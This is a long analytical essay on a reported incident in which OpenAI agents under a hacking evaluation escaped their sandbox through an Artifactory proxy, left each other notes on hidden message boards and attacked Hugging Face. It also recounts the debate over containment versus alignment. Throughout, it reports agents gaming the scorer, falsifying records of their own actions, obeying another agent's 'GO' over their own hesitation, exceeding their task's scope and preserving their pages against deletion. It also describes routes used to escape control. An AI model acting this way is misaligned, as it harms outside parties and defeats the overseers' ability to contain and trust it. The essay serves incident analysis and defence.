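OpenAI discovered its own involvement partly by chance. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

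The public learned the story in stages. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the message board or the outage. Both became public on August 5, when OpenAI gave a last-minute presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem after the outage. The August 26 report described several warning signs that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, does not fault a company for changing its account if it dates each correction, because readers can then see what the company knew at the time.

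### The one permitted way out

The sandboxes for these tests had no direct internet connection. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores copies of public software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch those packages. In May and again in July, agents found flaws that let them make Artifactory fetch other things, which gave them internet access too.

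OpenAI's other network limits worked better. On July 9, an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Cowork's allowlist.

Artifactory also let agents communicate with one another. OpenAI had given many of them the same login, which allowed both reading and writing files, so they could leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. This is the first kind of leak on Lampson's 1973 list, storage that someone else can read later. A separate, read-only copy for each run would probably have prevented it.

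After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and restricted the requests they could make. But it kept Artifactory, which had other flaws. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8, the day after the tests resumed. That afternoon they had a new message board, written in folder names. Rebuilding the service had erased the old board, but the research model still had its earlier training, part of which took place while the agents had a message board and internet access.

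### A known flaw and a slow stop

Most of the important flaws were zero-days, so OpenAI could not have patched them in advance, but one was already public. On July 19, agents noticed that the machine running Artifactory had a Linux kernel with this recently published flaw, and they used it to escape a container and take over the machine. This gave them more control over OpenAI's own network but had nothing to do with the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

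The incident also supports NOFire's argument against relying on containers. OpenAI has since required virtual machines for this kind of work. The report doesn't say how long the patch had been available. A short delay in installing it might once have been acceptable, but these agents could find a published attack and adapt it to the machine they were attacking.

OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Some of the worst damage happened between those times. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and at 15:59 they took over the machine.

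### Warnings that didn't reach the right people

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

The June 27 alert came even closer to exposing the problem. Responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the scanning may have looked harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce that kind of activity.

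By July 5, two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board. The responders that day found an unauthorised administrator account, treated it as a break-in to one service, and repaired that service competently. Someone who also knew about the May sighting might have asked why agents in separate tests were talking to each other at all, and kept the tests off for longer. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

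### Cheating for a score

OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behaviour to reward hacking. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the intended flaw.

They kept going because the paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that a second check would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how this check worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), so agents that already had the correct flag gained nothing from the break-in.

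Hugging Face had concluded that the agents broke in to steal solutions, and OpenAI gave the same reason in its July statement. If the outside researchers are right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The researchers found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing this, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read, though the two findings may concern different records. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a false entry could also mislead a human investigator.

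### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some gap is expected, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to look for help.

The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, although repeated failure can't prove that a particular task is impossible. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. The longer it let them reason, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and find the message board. It had let some of them reason far longer than its products allow, to find the limit of their abilities.

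Some tasks outside ExploitGym were also impossible. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach without the internet. It tried to break into Artifactory and failed. The agent that left the first note, on May 12, was also missing a file. OpenAI hadn't meant the spreadsheet task to be impossible, but it says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

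### Messages and borrowed goals

OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents using a dedicated tool. OpenAI thinks its agents generalised from this training and began to collaborate without the tool. An agent would leave a file in a shared location, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the file, realise that other agents were present, and reply.

The agents on the July board soon became loosely organised. One sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Others recruited agents with little time left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the group. Coordination often broke down, and one agent complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

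Agents also adopted one another's goals. One was preparing to run commands on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and that its task didn't cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no authority to approve the commands. Its message resembled a prompt injection, except that no outside attacker had written it.

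Such hesitation was often brief. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Even while the group was breaking into Hugging Face's servers, one agent rejected another's proposal to send a dataset's owner a polite email requesting access. It called this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

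### What the training records showed

OpenAI then searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour. These models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even if that was cheating.

In one example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site didn't allow. The agent found that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to change the time and earned a reward.

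OpenAI reports that cheating rose over the training runs behind the research model, and that probing of the infrastructure rose during one run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. For persistence and borrowed goals, OpenAI relies mostly on evidence from the tests themselves.

These trends are consistent with training having taught the model to behave this way, but OpenAI says only that training "may have contributed". A comparison with a model trained without the flawed tasks would be stronger evidence. OpenAI had also adjusted its monitors to look for these specific behaviours, which makes them better at finding past cases but could make them wrongly flag ambiguous ones.

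The instructions and software around a model also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Even that reduction might not have prevented the breach. By a crude calculation, a hundredth of the 700 agents that joined the attack is seven, and a single agent found the 14 keys and shared them.

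### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

The agents entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies two flaws in that system that let a dataset run code on the company's servers. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it says a combination of those alerts exposed the intrusion.

Hugging Face's later reconstruction found that separate alerts had fired, but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The main break-in also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

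The company closed both flaws, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters and reported the attack to law enforcement. While fighting off the intrusion, its responders recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents were using as a base. They eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. Language models helped them do this in hours instead of the usual days.

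### When guardrails stopped the responders

For this analysis, Hugging Face's responders had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails on the first models they tried blocked the requests. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's. According to noze, Claude Opus and Fable treated analyzing an attack as equivalent to launching one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data, and any stolen credentials in it, inside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

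In *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes similar trouble during a security review of his team's open-source agent. Claude Code and Codex both stopped early or offered a weaker model, so the team switched to open-weight models. Ng has some stake in this account, because the software his team switched to was its own agent, the one under review.

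A guardrail can't be used to determine from malicious code alone who sent it or why. In this case, guardrails stopped the people investigating the attack, while OpenAI had turned off its own for the agents carrying it out. Labs try to avoid blocking defenders by verifying them in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. That may help next time, but a small company that has never applied could still be blocked during an emergency. Open-weight models avoid this problem because whoever runs them decides what to allow, but that also helps attackers.

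### OpenAI's remedies

The first of four headings in OpenAI's response is security and containment. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It also forbids any indirect route to the internet, like the one Artifactory provided. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services these workloads can still reach, and it uses its own models to look for new ways out of containment.

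OpenAI extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Before July, it had monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the monitor depends on models continuing to write down their plans openly. The agents did so in July, and those that planned to falsify their actions did not seem to hide their reasoning.

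The alignment work addresses each of the behaviours OpenAI identified. New graders assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward the model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their original permissions over long tasks. OpenAI also set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training. Rewarding models for stopping seems promising, because giving them a working exit was effective in Anthropic's replays.

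The fourth heading, incident response, covers who must hear about a warning and who can stop or restart a run. In June, the on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives in late July. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI also slowed down because tests had shown that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that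 OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board in June. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI had known about the agents' use of the wiki for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and is now writing rules for disclosing such cases. OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during tests by Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's exercises.

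A real incident tested the new safeguards on September 20, when an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert quickly and a person acknowledged it after three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours before somebody stopped it. Detection had improved greatly since May, but OpenAI still couldn't reliably stop a run, and the agent had again escaped through a supporting service.

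On September 25 OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second such halt in three months. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

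The legal consequences remain unclear. In August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer break-ins. A Senate investigation has since begun.

OpenAI resumed training on October 23. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment for training and testing and says the company's strongest models had tried to break out of it. OpenAI says the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

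## Containment failure or alignment failure

People who agreed on most of the facts about the Hugging Face break-in drew opposite lessons from it. Many security practitioners think OpenAI mainly needs better engineering, because it told its models to hack, turned down their safeguards and ran the models in a badly built sandbox. Many people who work on alignment focus instead on the models attacking a company that nobody had asked them to attack. They think better engineering only delays the next escape, because the models will keep looking for a way out and get better at finding one.

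Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call this polarisation counterproductive and think both groups have made important points. There is also disagreement within each group. Security experts on one panel disagreed about how much difference the incident had made, and one of the best objections to the alignment argument came from an alignment researcher.

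### The practitioners' case

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, held that panel with the Cloud Security Alliance and summarised it in *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. Joshua Wright, a technical director at the security firm Counter Hack, found no new technique in the attack. The agents escaped a sandbox, gained extra privileges, moved from machine to machine and stole credentials, as human intruders have done for decades. They mixed clever moves with baffling ones, such as repeating the same action over and over, and Wright rated them well below the best human attackers. They still succeeded because they pursued one goal for days in networks with common weaknesses.

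Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the model had not gone rogue. SANS paraphrased him as saying that it did what it was told but should not have been able to. He therefore saw a failure of testing and containment, which engineers and managers can fix.

Thomas Ptacek blamed OpenAI more bluntly. In a comment that Willison quotes, he wrote that the break-in was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that the sandbox's caching proxy, Artifactory, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI could probably have preinstalled most of the software the agents needed.

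Joshua Saxe, a security researcher interviewed in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, said basic, known practices such as better sandboxing would have stopped these incidents. He found it ironic that people at the leading labs talk about safety all the time while their security practices are not very good.

A major advantage of this argument is that OpenAI can act on it, since it can remove a proxy without first working out what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's records also support the argument. The outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly, and staff could have ended the incident before the attack on Hugging Face if they had acted on the sightings in May or June.

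The word "known" needs qualifying, though, because most of the important flaws were zero-days, and Willison called the attack "very sophisticated" after reading Hugging Face's reconstruction. Wright can still be right, because looking for new flaws is an old technique, and a good sandbox is designed to withstand the failure of any one part. Saxe limited his claim to what AI could do at the time, "or maybe three months ago".

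### The alignment case

Nobody at OpenAI asked its models to attack Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers this more important than anything about the sandbox. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), he rejects the defence that the model was following instructions, comparing it to telling someone to make money and then excusing them for robbing banks.

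He also had evidence from outside this sandbox. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on the institute's tests 12.6% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol noticed the rule it was breaking and broke it anyway. The older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cheated most often by attacking a system other than the target. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it had described another internal model that kept trying to get out of its sandboxes and often succeeded.

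A badly chosen proxy explains how the agents got out, but not why they were trying to, or why models from two labs do similar things in other people's tests. Mowshowitz concludes that "A stronger box is not the answer". Engineers can close each route after a model finds it, but a more capable model that is just as inclined to look will find routes they missed. He wants OpenAI to change its training so that models stop trying to get out, and admits that nobody knows how to do this.

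*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the inclination comes from the later stages of training. A language model first learns to predict text, which in practice teaches it to imitate people. Companies then train it on longer tasks, such as coding and hacking, and reward it for succeeding. Alexander argues that this later training gives the model goals built around success, which it will pursue in ways its makers never intended. OpenAI's training records, published the following month, fit his account fairly well, since cheating had earned high scores and become more common.

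Seeing the problem as an alignment failure does more to explain it than to fix it. Training against bad behaviour can backfire. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, because a penalised model might learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Some people who see the problem this way therefore want the whole industry to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading labs signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

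A person can also accept that a stronger virtual machine isn't enough and still want containment. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared OpenAI to someone who leaves an expert lockpicker alone in a locked room, and said that buying a different brand of lock after he escapes would be the wrong lesson. The commenter instead proposed other forms of containment, either posting a guard or cutting every connection between the test machines and the outside world.

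Mowshowitz predicted that all of this would happen again, and about two months later another OpenAI agent got out through DNS. He also expected OpenAI to relax its strict new controls once it had patched the flaws. So far that looks wrong, since OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training in October.

### OpenAI accepts parts of both

In its July statement, OpenAI treated the break-in mainly as a failure of infrastructure. It promised tighter controls, even if they slowed its research, and said more briefly that it would strengthen the models' alignment. By late August, it was calling the incident a "warning shot" and describing four behaviors of its agents as misalignment, though it still put security first among its remedies.

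Combining containment with better training is sensible. A better-trained model could still make a mistake that containment would catch, and containment with an unknown flaw is safer if the model doesn't look for flaws.

OpenAI was less convincing when it called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that diverted agents from their goals. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and it concedes that at its scale it can't easily ensure that every task has a solution, so those two conditions will probably recur. The messages were more unusual, although the agents took only a day to replace the board OpenAI had erased.

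### Turning off the classifiers

Alignment training changes the model itself, while a classifier only filters its inputs or outputs. Some people who replied to Ptacek confused the two when they argued that the incident couldn't reveal an alignment failure because OpenAI had turned the alignment features off for the test. Removing a classifier doesn't change the model, and it gives observers a clearer view of what the training produced.

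However, OpenAI may have changed more than the classifiers. In its July statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that all the models had "reduced cyber refusals". A model can learn to refuse during training, so the tested version of GPT-5.6 Sol may itself have differed from the one customers use.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, raised a more serious doubt. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, because he understood that the company often experiments with such models. If so, the incident can't show that alignment training fails. He warned people worried about misalignment that they would look foolish if they claimed too much and more evidence came out. Astral Codex Ten quotes him with respect but points out that he was guessing.

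His guess is more plausible for the research model, which did most of the damage, than for Sol, a commercial product. Whether or not he is right, the argument that trained models can do this no longer depends on the OpenAI case, because models with alignment training also attacked strangers in tests by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure doesn't fit well with either the containment or the alignment explanation, because it came from using the instructions and software in OpenAI's products, apparently without retraining the model or strengthening its containment. A test without those instructions and software may therefore overstate the danger to ordinary customers. It is a better guide to the danger inside a lab, where researchers remove them on purpose.

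Barnes thinks labs should run such tests because otherwise nobody learns the full extent of what a model can do. She notes that a lab could have avoided the trouble by testing less thoroughly. Leaving the classifiers on would have made the July test safer but much less informative.

### Whether it did what it was told

Taken literally, Martin's phrase is wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, ExploitGym's instructions to the agents were to solve its problems using "the intended method". The agents plainly did not follow those instructions when they stole information from another company.

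David Spies, whom Alexander quotes in the same post, explains why that instruction was hard to follow. ExploitGym gives an agent a known flaw and tests whether it can turn that flaw into a working attack. Real software has other flaws, so the designers added a language model to judge afterwards whether the agent had used the right one. An agent that sees two possible routes can't tell which the judge will accept, so it can either guess or try to find out how the judge decides. OpenAI's version of the test left out the judge, but the agents thought there was one, so they had the same incentive to find out.

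Alexander answers that the agents disobeyed their instructions and did what their training had rewarded. He also thinks "only doing what it was told" describes how misalignment was always going to work. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible obeys perfectly by converting the whole world into paperclips.

Penetration testers have their own reason to reject Martin's phrase. A client who hires a tester to attack one company has not told the tester to attack another. On the same panel, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance pointed out that a human red team, the group a company hires to attack it, works to a scope and a schedule, while agents have neither. OpenAI's failure to set those limits was a containment failure by the profession's own standards, but it didn't amount to an instruction to attack Hugging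 Face.

Still, Martin may have meant only that OpenAI told the models to hack and they hacked. In that looser sense he has a point, and the disagreement is about how much a user should have to spell out. One of Ptacek's correspondents wanted a model that would attack his own software until it had found every flaw, and said such a model would be aligned with him. Another asked whether he would be happy if it also broke into his email, in case he had discussed any flaws there. Most people would object to that but wouldn't think to forbid it beforehand.

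Séb Krier of Google DeepMind suggested that the best case was an unrestricted model following its instructions. Mowshowitz replied that this would be a terrible best case. He wants a model to follow the intent behind a request, and he sees the classic danger as a model that follows the literal wording whatever the consequences.

The argument over whether the agents went "rogue" is partly about vocabulary. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", but adds that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Somebody could have found those computers and switched them off. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents had not gone rogue by that definition, so Martin was right.

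In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises how OpenAI judged the models' intent. He says OpenAI relied on a single assessment made at the start of the test. An agent can gain new abilities during a long task, such as administrator rights, and he thinks each one should prompt a fresh decision about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

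### Whether an older model could have done it

Ptacek believed an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable software built around it, could have escaped in this way and then hacked into most networks. He argued that breaking into a network mostly means noticing mistakes people made when they set it up, which is easier than finding new flaws in software that experts have already examined closely.

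People who disagreed pointed to the zero-days. They also doubted that a year-old model could sustain a long attack, since the best models of 2025 could reliably handle only tasks that took a person a few hours. Mowshowitz was sure that the break-in required a model that can find flaws and link them without direction, and he thought very few models could do that.

On July 22, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had published the details, Ptacek guessed that the flaws would turn out to be fairly simple. He was partly right. The Artifactory flaw that first got the agents online is a type that web testers routinely look for, but the agents also found several other unknown flaws and combined them over many days. His claim remains an expert's guess until somebody tests a 2025 model in a copy of the same environment.

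Even if he is right, the alignment argument still holds, because he was describing a model inside software that somebody had built to attack networks. Nobody built anything to attack Hugging Face, and the agents picked that target themselves. His claim is about how much skill an attack requires. If an old model that anyone can download is good enough, sandboxes everywhere need to be better than their owners supposed, and the practitioners' case becomes more urgent.

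Newer models make containment harder to engineer. The tester whom Schneier quotes on virtual machines, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, used GPT-5.6-Cyber. He had expected the model to escape, but "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". Even giving the virtual machine a display added code that the model could attack. Sceptics reply that even a very capable model needs a specific flaw to escape, and that the same models can help defenders find flaws first. That is true, but teams running agents now are still exposed to flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

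### Matthew Green as referee

The cryptographer Matthew Green, who belongs to neither camp, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that he tries hard not to work on AI and is "mostly trying to referee arguments made by others".

He concedes a good deal to the practitioners. He says OpenAI's security team "didn't exactly cover itself in glory", citing the sighting in May that led to nothing and the repair in July, when OpenAI rebuilt the Artifactory machine without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

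But he doesn't blame OpenAI alone. Anthropic had found similar incidents, and Google's Gemini had attacked some websites. Outside investigators were still finding traces of agents on public sites in September. Kapoor and Narayanan mention one such case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Because several labs were involved, incompetence at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, although the labs could share the same bad habits.

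Green's most original argument is about computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green says a worm made of text would need a message that hijacks the agent that reads it, and an agent that will carry the message to the next agent.

OpenAI's agents came close to supplying both when they left each other instructions in Artifactory and acted on them. Green writes that if Artifactory were replaced with email, Slack, WhatsApp or a shared document, and the training runs with different people's personal assistants, the result would be "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

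Sandboxes alone may not stop a worm that spreads between mail assistants. A mail assistant has to read messages from outside and send its own, so the worm could travel entirely through channels that each owner had approved, even if every sandbox worked perfectly.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI's agents were copies of a couple of models working on the same test, and most of the notes helped whoever read them. A user's mail assistant has less reason to obey a stranger's message and pass it on. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will spread prompt injections that copy themselves, but says nobody had yet seen one in the wild.

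Others had expected a worm sooner. Lemmer-Webber (2026) predicted one in March, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attacker used the compromised release of Cline to install OpenClaw on about 4,000 computers. That attack wasn't a worm, because the installed agents didn't infect anyone else. Researchers have since demonstrated a self-copying attack on OpenClaw that needed only a single message to start. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that agents would also let a worm adapt as it spreads. A patch can stop a conventional worm, which usually depends on one or two flaws, but an adaptive worm could look for another way in.

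In the Lobsters thread *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, one programmer described a chatbot he had built years earlier. The model couldn't choose its server or channels, and it "never escaped". Another participant, who spends much of the working day promoting this kind of restriction, called it the bare minimum for any agent but doubted that it was enough. Green's argument supports that doubt, because the chatbot could spread a worm without escaping, by repeating something to another bot in the same channel.

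A worm keeps spreading if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. Suppose a hijacked agent sends the worm's message to 50 others and 5% of them obey. It hijacks 2.5 new agents on average, so the worm grows. Better training lowers the share that obey. At 1%, each hijacked agent hijacks only half an agent on average, and the worm dies out. Containment lowers the number of agents that each one can contact. If every agent can message only ten others, the worm dies out even when 5% obey.

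Real agents would be less predictable than this. Many of them run the same few models, so a message that works on one agent may work on nearly all the others running the same model. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring against a worm than against separate attacks, and limiting an agent's contacts is worthwhile even if its model resists almost every attack.

### Where to put the next effort

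Kapoor and Narayanan also seek a middle position, but theirs is closer to the practitioners' view. They consider these incidents primarily a security problem and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also think companies need more than 30-year-old security practices, because agents will keep improving and the methods for restraining them will have to improve too. They expect extra money to do more good if spent on those methods than on alignment research. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

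They disagree with many alignment writers about how bad an escape would be. They think a rogue agent isn't automatically a catastrophe, and that society should defend against specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. They take the recent incidents as a sign that dangers will appear gradually, because these came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and had done little serious harm. Alexander finds small first incidents less reassuring, and says a mild cough can be the first symptom of cancer.

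The evidence so far supports spending on containment first, because it would have prevented most of the harm in these cases and engineers know how to build it. But the evidence doesn't support relying on containment alone. The article in *The Stack* that quotes Keirstead on the sandbox also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received a warning about its training approach after models escaped their environments in earlier tests. The warning came from seeing how the models behaved, and a perfect sandbox might have hidden that behaviour until a customer ran the models in a weaker one.

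Defenders can make progress without settling the argument. Like Rehberger, the Coalition for Secure AI treats agents as potential insiders. It counts anything with access and ability as an insider, whatever its intentions, so the same precautions cover an agent that bypasses a control to finish its work and one that an attacker has hijacked.

### What practitioners changed

Since July, practitioners have published much more advice than accounts of their own changes. Mogull told security leaders to strengthen the boundaries around their one to three most important groups of applications, and then to plant canaries, such as fake files or passwords that no honest user would touch, so that an intruder sets off an alarm. His 30-, 60- and 90-day plan also includes rebuilding the response process to handle swarms of agents, the only behaviour in the incident that he considered new.

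His colleague Rob T. Lee recommended rehearsing against a quieter attacker. OpenAI's agents were noisy because nobody had told them to be stealthy, and a criminal would give that instruction. Wright added that future models will learn from everything written about this attack, including its mistakes, so alarms based on familiar patterns will go out of date faster. Canaries should stay useful longer because anyone who touches them sets them off.

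This advice is mostly for people in Hugging Face's position and is less useful to developers who run agents and want to avoid being in OpenAI's. The Trail of Bits experiment is more useful to those developers. Its conclusion was that everyone has to reassess how good their sandboxes are.

The best-documented changes are Hugging Face's faster alerts and OpenAI's offline environment for training and testing. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to the risks of testing a model before its release. Willison's external sandboxes fit the lesson that practitioners drew from July, but he doesn't present them as a response to it.
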